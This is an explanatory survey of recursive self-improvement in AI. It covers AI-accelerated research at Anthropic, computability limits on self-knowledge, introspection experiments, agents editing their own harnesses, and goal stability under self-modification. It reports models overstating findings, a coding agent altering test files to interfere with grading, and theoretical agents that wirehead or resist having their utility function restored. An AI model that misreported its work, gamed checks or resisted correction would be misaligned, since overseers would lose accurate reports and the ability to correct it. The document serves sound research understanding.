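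Even with unlimited chips, the tasks that AI cannot yet do could slow research down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency gives more AI labour for the same computing power, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks left to people limit the overall speed. If people have to do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most ten times as fast. Going faster would require reducing the share that people do, because making the AI cheaper to run would not help.

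### How fast is one company moving?

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

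The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

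METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions matter most for the claims about causes and about the future. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the analysis of bottlenecks is also missing, even though one of METR's main conclusions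 is that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The doubling on benchmarks therefore has decent public support, but the 80% figure and the lack of bottlenecks depend largely on trust in METR's judgement.

### What do the code figures imply?

Anthropic has also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, a figure that Chen and colleagues quote. The company's securities filing of October 2026 put the share above 90% for September, according to Infobae. These figures don't measure speed, since AI could write all of a company's code without the company working any faster.

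The amount of code is more useful. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated what this implies for researchers' total output. If researchers once spent half their time on code, AI helps only with code, and σ between code and other work is 1, their output rises by:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The result hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, and stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for values of σ from 0.5 to 2. If code and other work are complements, code can only have grown eightfold if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If they are substitutes, researchers must have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code.

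This robustness is a coincidence of using eight as the input. The October filing reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Putting 45 into the same formulas gives a gain of 3.7 times with σ = 0.5 and about 12 times with σ = 2. The larger the code figure gets, the less we can infer from it about research unless someone also measures how researchers spend their time.

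More code may also not mean more useful code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers with AI wrote more lines for each task, perhaps 1.8 times as many. Kwa corrects the eightfold figure for this and for AI's smaller effect on high-stakes code, and gets a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code does jobs nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's central guess is still about 2.5, though he says some of his colleagues disagree.

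Making researchers more productive speeds up a company's research and development by a smaller factor, because the researchers still share a limited supply of computing power. Under one estimate that Kwa uses, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research and development about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's most direct measure of Claude's role is the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so an independent check would be valuable. The rise matters more than the level, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest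 took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the speedup would have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead.

### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, infers from the faster progress how much AI must be helping researchers. Better models come from more training compute and better software. If each provided half of the earlier progress and only software sped up, the rate of software progress would have to triple for the overall rate to double. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If these are equally important and σ is 1, tripling the rate with the same growth in computing power takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for other reasonable values, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly four to nine times as much.

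Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of help has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the current multiple is about ten, and Anthropic employees informally report about twelve.

These figures are much higher than Kwa's, and the difference depends partly on METR's starting number. With the estimate of 1.4 from all developers, software progress would need to be 1.8 times as fast and labour about 3.2 times as productive, which is close to what Kwa found in the code. Self-reports only weakly support the higher figure. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, but if the staff also overestimate their speedup, the higher figure is too high.

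Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. If AI help instead doubled the pace of research once and then stopped growing, progress would jump and then slow down as ideas got harder to find. One year of faster progress looks much the same whether it comes from a one-time speedup or the start of an explosion.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderately. A given improvement in AI evidently provides more research labour than he had assumed. The speed-up also happened without a matching rise in the growth of computing power, which counts against the strongest bottleneck theories. In the table above, for example, research effort could never more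 than double with σ = 0.5, and Cotra's calculation requires more than a doubling. But bottlenecks could still appear later, and Davidson thinks later ones were always the most plausible. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Research without a human lead

Tests of AI agents working alone have had less impressive results. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such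 methods.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the agents made poor use of feedback and did not change course when an approach was clearly leading nowhere. The agents could not arrive at good hypotheses, or work out what evidence would settle a question, by making small improvements.

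Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and models have improved since. Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions is more favourable to the models. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. However, the comparison tested the choice of a next step within a project, which is easier than choosing the project itself.

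The poor results are compatible with METR's doubling, because a company can go much faster when AI writes the code, runs the experiments and finds the bugs, while people choose the ideas. In the terms of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI has made much of the work more efficient, but people still have to do some tasks. Epoch's test is especially relevant because a self-improving system would have to find better training methods. The gain was easy to measure, so the lack of a clear score can't fully explain the difficulty.

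### A company is not a single system

A company that uses each Claude model to help build the next has a recursive loop in the broad sense. Unlike an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites itself, a Claude model that writes training code helps produce a different model, which the company trains and tests before it replaces the old one. Chen and colleagues describe automated research as compounding across systems rather than within one.

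The two loops also run at different speeds. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks with a fixed model. A company that can replace the model itself has far more room to improve, but each round takes months and needs a new training run. The gain from one round of this larger loop can also be small. Whitfill and Wu report that discoveries by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. That saving is valuable to a company that spends billions on training, but it hardly speeds up the search for further improvements.

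Anthropic's progress also depends on the researchers it hires, the chips it buys with its revenue and investors' money, and what it learns from its customers. A copy of Claude running on its own would have the model's research ability but none of these resources, so METR's factor of two is not an estimate of how fast such a copy could improve itself.

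## How well can a system know itself?

A self-improving system would waste less effort if it could tell in advance which changes to itself would work. Hyperon's designers hoped that a little self-understanding would lead to more. But "self-understanding" covers several abilities, and having one does not guarantee the others. The coding agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks might have a complete description of itself, such as a copy of all its code. It might be able to predict what it will do, such as which 40 tasks it will solve. Or it might be able to predict what a change will do, such as which other tasks a new file viewer would let it solve.

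### A program that contains itself

A complete self-description can seem impossible, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. An English instruction shows the way out:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. The same trick works in the programming language Python:

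```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text stored in `s` is a template for the whole program, with a gap marked `%r`. The last command fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is exactly the line above. Programmers call such a program a quine. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann used a similar design for a machine that reproduces itself. It follows a blueprint to build a new machine, then gives the new machine a copy of the blueprint.

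A program can do more with its own text than print it. If both `print` commands measure the length of the text instead, the line becomes:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

This prints 51, the number of characters in the line. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises the trick. Let *f* be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. Then some program *e* exists for which:

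behaviour of *e* = behaviour of *f*(*e*)

In the example, *f* turns any program *x* into one that prints the length of *x*, so *e* prints the length of *e*. A programmer can write any program as if it started with a complete copy of its own text.

### The limits of prediction

A program can also use this access to its own text to make a general predictor wrong. Suppose a predictor could solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it would eventually stop or run forever. By the recursion theorem, some program runs the predictor on its own text and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The predictor is wrong about that program, so no such predictor can exist.

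Rice's theorem extends the limit to almost everything a program does. If some programs have a property of input and output, such as never producing a negative number, and others lack it, then no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about its own reasoning, whereas these results restrict what it can work out about its behaviour. They also apply to changes to the system, because doing better than the present version is a property of behaviour too.

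*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no universal certifier of improvements exists and that two alternatives also fail. The first is a system that only has to find one improvement in a list of candidates whenever the list contains one. It fails because the list can include a program that performs badly if the system picks it and well if the system doesn't. The second is a certifier that makes random choices, which fails even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

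Guarantees are possible again when every test has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, because the system can run every test. But such a guarantee covers only the score on the time-limited test. The paper constructs a chain of updates in which that score rises every round while true performance falls.

The theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but people or machines can still prove properties of particular programs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* gives an example in which an agent learns a yes-or-no rule about numbers from a teacher and must know when it can stop asking. The agent knows that the rule picks out some of a number's last three binary digits and gives "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. It asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and is told no, yes and yes. Two rules still fit, "the last two digits differ"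 and "the third digit from the end is 1", and they disagree about the number 1. A short proof shows that asking about 1, 2 and 4 instead would have settled the answer for every number. Finding a sufficient set of questions is easy for this family of programs, though no general procedure can do it for every family.

Even when a prediction is possible, a full simulation may be too slow. Suppose a system needs ten steps to simulate one of its own. In an hour, it can simulate only the next six minutes of its behaviour. If it would spend those six minutes simulating itself, the simulated copy would cover only 36 seconds. A self-model that runs faster than the system has to leave something out, which may make its predictions wrong. Alternatively, the system can run a changed copy and see what happens, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

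### The introspection threshold

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proposed in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that lasting self-improvement requires a minimum level of self-knowledge. They borrowed the idea of a threshold from von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. They conjecture that the threshold for self-improvement is introspection, which they define as a system's capacity to simulate its own operation and use the results to choose changes.

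Their formal model is a program *e* with two parts:

*e* = φ(*H*) ‖ *H*

*H* is the body, which does all the work, φ(*H*) is a stored description of the body, and ‖ joins the two texts. In each round, the program does four things:

1. It rebuilds its complete text from the description.
2. It simulates itself for at most *T* steps.
3. It evaluates the record of the simulation.
4. It outputs a modified version, which runs next.

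The limit of *T* steps ensures that the simulation always ends, which avoids the halting problem.

A system is capable of "complete directed self-modification" if it can work out and make any edit to any part of its own text, leave the rest unchanged, and remain able to make further edits in the same way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's central argument is that this ability is equivalent to having the two-part structure, which they call reflective.

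The argument that the structure is sufficient uses a program that works through all possible texts until it has stored the target text, then switches to it. The argument that the structure is necessary starts from the edit "change nothing". A system that can make this edit must be able to produce its entire text. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must store a description and expand it, as a quine does.

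The argument for necessity assumes that the system receives none of its own text from outside and that it computes every edit itself. Most self-editing agents do not meet the first assumption. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reads its code from files, so it needs no built-in description. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recognise this exception but regard such systems as dependent on outside support. That may matter for full independence, but it hardly hinders self-improvement.

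The equivalence also concerns editing, not improvement. The program that can reach every text uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so it can reach worse versions as easily as better ones. The threshold therefore remains a conjecture, because the proof does not show that systems without complete introspection must stagnate or that systems with it will keep improving.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that language models have only "quasi-introspection", a partial and unreliable self-knowledge that varies by subject. They suggest three reasons. A model has no access to its own weights. One pass through its network allows only limited computation, although writing out its reasoning adds more. And its statements about itself may copy how people and earlier AI systems talk in its training data. They present this as a judgement about current designs, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

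### Staying within one computational layer

Chen and colleagues cite another limit from 2026, that finite internal self-modification keeps a system within its current "computational layer". They take this to mean that repeated internal revision cannot produce the qualitative jump in capability that many accounts of recursive self-improvement assume. The underlying theorem is from Chien-Ping Lu's *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*.

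A layer is the set of all yes-or-no problems that programs with access to some resource *A*, such as a database, can solve correctly for every input. Suppose a system rewrites its problem solver, evaluator and improvement procedure any number of times, and computes each rewrite from its current state and *A*. One fixed program with access to *A* could simulate this whole history, so any problem the system learns to solve was in the layer from the start. No amount of self-revision therefore lets the system solve the halting problem for programs that use *A*.

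The theorem assumes exact answers, a process without true randomness, and a resource *A* that includes everything the system learns from outside, including answers from any new teacher it consults and results from any experiments it runs.

More importantly, a system's layer does not depend on how much time or memory it uses. Given unlimited memory, an old phone and a supercomputer belong to the same layer. Lu describes an agent that keeps adding answers to a table, so it responds quickly to more and more questions without leaving its layer. Lu states that the theorem sets no ceiling on practical improvement. An intelligence explosion like the one Good described could happen entirely within one layer, so Chen and colleagues make the result sound more restrictive than it is.

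### Can language models observe their own states?

Finding out how well a real language model knows itself takes experiments. Asking it is not enough, because a model trained on human writing can describe thoughts and feelings fluently whether or not the description is true. Researchers therefore look for "privileged access", which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with the way people know they are hungry without having to watch their own behaviour.

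One test is whether a model can predict itself better than another model can predict it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two experiments with opposite results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

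Some apparent self-knowledge also has a simpler explanation. After writing a sentence, a model could identify its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, so they probably inferred it from the text. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) did find privileged access in leading models with a benchmark built for the purpose, but success did not carry over easily between models or tasks.

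A more direct method is to change a model's internal state and see whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. As a model processes text, it computes temporary numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing that concept. He then added the pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept and noticed the injection before writing the word, so that it could not have learned the answer by reading its own output.

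At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. To check whether the injections simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. The injections did not increase its "yes" answers.

Even so, the model usually failed. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

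Later studies found the effect in other models but showed that it is fragile. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models made no false reports in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. But they often noticed an injection and then named the wrong concept, which suggests that they could tell something was unusual but not what it was. Detection also varied by concept. Of the 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model detected 242 at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often.

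A model's reports about its internal state can depend more on the prompt than on the state itself. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was 75.2% accurate at telling trials with an injection from trials without one. When the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, accuracy fell to 37.9%, mainly because the model now reported injections in 97% of the trials that had none. Without these control trials, the change could have looked like better self-knowledge.

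*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) reports the clearest negative result. The researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could still read it from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could name the state without error. Yet only one of their tests produced more reports of it than matched controls did, by 2.2 percentage points. A system that relied on self-reports to find its own faults could miss an influence like this.

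These experiments also test a narrower ability than self-improvement requires. A model could notice an unusual activation without knowing which weights produce its mistakes, let alone what changing them would do.

### Do agents know what their edits will do?

Some self-improving agents must predict the effect of each edit, which makes their self-knowledge easy to measure. Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), one of the methods in SelfImprove-Bench, works this way. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 edit the harness of a coding agent that used the same model. For each set of edits, the editor predicted which tasks they would fix and which they might break. The table compares these predictions with the results on 89 tasks, averaged over nine rounds.

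| | Predictions that came true | By chance | Actual changes it predicted | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fixed | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks broken | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The editor predicted about half of the repairs, roughly five times the rate expected by chance, but only one in nine of the breakages. Repairs are probably easier to predict because an editor studies the failures it wants to fix, while an edit can cause damage anywhere. Some tasks also switch between success and failure by luck, so even a perfect self-model could not have predicted every change.

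An edit can also succeed when the editor's detailed predictions are wrong. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a coding agent that often wrote correct fixes but also changed the test files, which interfered with the grading. An edit aimed at this problem raised the score from 10.0 to 62.5, but only one of the five repairs that the editor had predicted for particular tasks happened.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's records are less encouraging. The machine chooses at random which failure to diagnose. If the diagnosis works, the resulting edit should repair that failure more often than the agent's other failures. Rong He checked 145 edits from six public runs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). Twelve repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice of failure made no difference. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit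 repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

Rong He simulated a version of the machine that used its normal rules to choose which agents to build on, but whose edits had no effect on average, some helping and some hurting. The median best score was 51%. Selection from unguided edits could therefore account for the machine's whole rise from 20% to 50%, although the simulation does not prove that it did. The instructions also asked for general improvements, so an edit could be useful without repairing the failure that prompted it.

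The records also don't show larger gains from edits to better agents. This weakens the earlier evidence that the machine's better coders also made better edits, since their main advantage may have been breaking their own code less often.

Failure reports can guide an edit in simpler settings. In a controlled experiment, Rong He had small models revise their own instructions. Qwen3-4B's repair rate was 20 percentage points higher when it was shown the failure it was supposed to fix than when it was shown a similar one. The increase for Phi-4-mini was 7 points and not statistically significant. But repairing the intended failure did not reliably raise scores on held-out questions.

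Editors can also learn from the results of their edits. *Harness-R1* (2026) trained an editor with 9 billion weights by rerunning the tasks after each edit and rewarding it for measured gains. The editor reached 53.6%, compared with 48.8% for GLM-5.2, a much larger model without this training. This suggests that experience with the results of edits can matter more than a model's general ability.

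### Readable code, unreadable weights

An agent can usually read its whole harness, but not its weights. Even at one token (a short piece of text) per weight, a model with 30 billion weights would fill a million-token prompt 30,000 times. Reading them would not help much anyway, since each skill is spread across many weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang add that any description a model formed of its own weights would be approximate, and that the errors could grow with each round of changes.

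Reading the whole harness also does not show how the agent will behave, because that depends on how the model responds to it. The editor in the AHE experiment could read every part, but it took tests to show their effects. Adding only the new memory raised the score from 69.7% to 75.3%, and adding only the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. When Lin and colleagues tested the new memory, tools and control code separately, the gains added up to 11.1 points, but the complete new harness gained only 7.3. One reason was that several parts told the agent to check its work again, which used up time on long tasks.

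A system could gain more self-knowledge from an explicit record of its abilities and typical failures, kept outside the model, or from detectors that find meaningful patterns in its activations. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang consider both promising but warn that these methods capture only part of the system. If a system used such a record to choose changes to itself, it could damage an ability that the record left out.

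## Would a system keep its goals as it rewrites itself?

A change that makes a system more capable could also alter its goals. A system has goal stability if its highest-level goals stay the same while the rest of it changes. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would protect their goals without being told to.

A system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goals will judge changes to itself the same way. Replacing a goal would be very bad by the standard of that goal, because later versions of the system would pursue the new one, probably at the expense of the old one, for as long as they ran. For example, an agent that loves books might change its goal at an arsonist's suggestion and end up burning them. Omohundro calls goal protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract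 it.

A conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), adds three exceptions. A system might have a goal about its own stored goals that it can best achieve by changing them. A system short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. A system might also give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and show this desire to others to deter attacks. The last case seems the most likely to matter in practice, because it requires only that other agents can threaten the system.

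Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require a system to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by then the goal is no longer one it has, so it is not failing to pursue its own goals. This is a fair objection to the claim that all rational agents must preserve their goals. It does not refute the narrower prediction that a system built to compare futures by its present goals will usually keep them.

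### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an agent has a utility function, which gives every situation a score from 0 to 1, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and may also replace its utility function or policy. A score *k* steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

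Suppose such an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns its score by making legal moves and winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it submits the command depends on how it values the future. Let *u* and π be its present utility function and policy, and *u*′ and π′ the ones it would have afterwards:

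- **Hedonistic:** E[Σ γᵏ*u*′ | π]. The agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then.
- **Ignorant:** E[Σ γᵏ*u* | π]. The agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its moves.
- **Realistic:** E[Σ γᵏ*u* | π′]. The agent uses its present utility function and predicts the moves that its modified self will make.

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.5 a move, and an agent with no reason to win earns 0.1. A steady score of *s* a move is then worth *s*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*s*. The three agents value their options as follows, counting from the next move.

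| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results are general. It is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to replace its utility function with one that gives a constant score of 1, because no plan can score higher. In the worst case, its only remaining tasks are to stay running and stop anyone from changing the function back. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and could do serious damage by accident.

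They prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by that function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the present policy is optimal, and a possible successor would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the successor has a lower expected value and the agent will not choose it. The agent can still adopt harmless changes, such as faster code that makes the same choices. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already shown that an optimal agent could leave itself unmodified. The later theorem is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal realistic agent.

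The guarantee has gaps even for a perfect optimiser. It does not stop the chess agent from altering the chess program to report wins that never happened, because that changes the input to the utility function, not the function itself. The guarantee also requires the agent to know what each modification would do, but the Löbian obstacle can prevent an agent that relies on proofs from establishing this. And the theorem covers only agents with an explicit utility function, so it does not apply to goals held in a prompt or in a model's weights.

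### Agents that are only nearly rational

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect optimisation. They studied ε-optimizers, agents whose choices have an expected value within ε of the best available. If such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss of future value at step *t*, judged by its original utility function, can be as large as:

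min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most that any agent could lose. The first term comes from discounting, which reduces a loss of δ at step *t* to γᵗ⁻¹δ when valued from the first step. Because the agent may overlook a discounted loss of up to ε, it may accept a loss of up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step *t*.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the error is a thousandth of the maximum value of 10. The possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the maximum after 66. The agent could therefore install a successor that performs perfectly for 66 steps and as badly as possible from then on, because the discounted loss at the time of the choice would be only about 0.01. With γ at 0.99 and the same relative error, total failure would take about 690 steps, so agents that discount the future more heavily can deteriorate sooner.

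Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is wrong by up to ε in each situation, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the example. With an error of 0.01 in its beliefs, it could lose up to about 1.65. These losses may matter, but self-modification doesn't make them grow, because the agent still rejects any successor that looks worse according to its almost correct knowledge.

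Tětek and colleagues derive worst cases and do not predict that a typical agent would deteriorate this quickly. Their agent can modify itself in any way at any time, runs indefinitely, discounts the future exponentially and has no human operator to correct it. Its errors have a fixed maximum size, whereas real errors would vary. Neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends directly on whether it has modified itself.

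The result requires discounting. By the same reasoning, an agent that ran for a limited time and did not discount could never accept an expected loss above ε. People who really cared that much less about the future would have no reason to object to the deterioration. But designers may use discounting only because planning far ahead is too difficult, and the agent can then sacrifice a future they care about.

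### What models write in their own prompts

Language models have no utility function that researchers can inspect, but researchers can test whether the models' stated values survive repeated editing. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each of the 54 runs began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. The instructions called for a better version in some runs and a happier version in others, and set no goal in the rest.

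Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs, and Stroganov extended one run by hand to 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity still recurred across all six models, although the wording varied, and they lasted through more than a hundred changes. The stated values could therefore persist without the prompts becoming stable.

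This is weaker evidence of goal stability than it may seem. The weights never changed, so the same trained model wrote every version and could keep putting the same values back. The study also measured the text of the prompts rather than the model's behavior, which can differ from its prompt. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites other experiments in which alignment-related results shifted over a short series of updates, and describes the effect of a long series as an open question.

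### Goals about how goals change

Goertzel's Hyperon design left open how a system's goals would develop as it rewrote itself. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals should change. A metagoal for goal stability is meant to keep the top-level goals nearly the same, while one for moderated goal evolution allows them to change only gradually. Goertzel does not treat permanent goals as the ideal because he expects advanced systems to keep growing into forms that their earlier versions could not understand.

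The simplest metagoal requires each change in the goals to be smaller than the last:

*d*(next goals, present goals) < *c* × *d*(present goals, previous goals)

Here *d* measures the distance between two sets of goals, and *c* is a number below 1. The system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on meeting this condition.

Suppose the first change moves the goals by 0.1, and each later change is at most 0.8 times the one before. The total drift is then at most:

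0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5

The goals converge, but possibly at a point five times as far from the original goals as the first change took them. If *c* were 0.95, the limit would be 2. Because the metagoal compares each change only with the previous one, not with the original goals, a system could satisfy it completely and still settle on goals its designers would have rejected.

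Goertzel bases the argument on the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction is a rule that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, such as "halve the number and add 1". Starting from 0, this rule gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, while starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, which the rule leaves unchanged. The theorem guarantees that a contraction has exactly one such fixed point and that every sequence approaches it. Goertzel applies the theorem to the probabilities of the system's possible states and concludes that the system should settle into a stable pattern of behaviour.

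The metagoal does not by itself make the system a contraction, because a contraction must bring different systems closer together and the metagoal only compares a system with its own past. Two systems could start with goals that are 3 apart, make identical, shrinking changes, and both satisfy the metagoal while staying 3 apart. A true contraction would be worse for goal stability, because the system would end up in the same place whatever goals its designers chose.

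Random disturbances could also carry the goals far from where they began. Goertzel expects such disturbances to keep the changes from shrinking to zero, and compares the system to a damped oscillator that random kicks keep in slight motion. But an oscillator has a spring that pulls it back to one position, and nothing in this metagoal does the same for the goals. If random disturbances moved the goals by 0.01 each time in unrelated directions, the typical drift after 10,000 changes would be about 1, twice the limit in the example without disturbances.

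Goertzel says that the proofs are only sketches and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or a rare event might cause a change too large to recover from. The system might also move between several stable sets of goals, or respond to small changes with sudden jumps. Later modifications might erode the metagoal's influence. The choice of *d* is another weakness, because very different goals can have similar wording, such as "share files only with permission" and "share files without permission".

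In more flexible versions, the metagoal and *d* can change too, as long as their changes also shrink. The system can then make a large change count as a small one by altering *d*, its measure of distance. Goertzel's analysis assumes a fixed measure outside the system that would expose this, but the system itself does not use it.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) has since used the contraction idea in a more specific design, applying it as a condition on an agent's goals and on the settings that regulate its behaviour. The condition is meant to stop small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour within a few cycles, which is a more modest aim than preserving the original goals indefinitely.

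### A limit on the pace of change

Goertzel thinks that a constant rate of shrinkage would eventually be too restrictive for a very intelligent system. His second approach only limits the size of each change:

*d*(next goals, present goals) ≤ *k*

With *k* set at 0.01, the goals could move by 0.5 in 50 changes. The approach therefore limits how far the goals can drift in each change, but the total drift is limited only by the range of systems that the metagoal allows.

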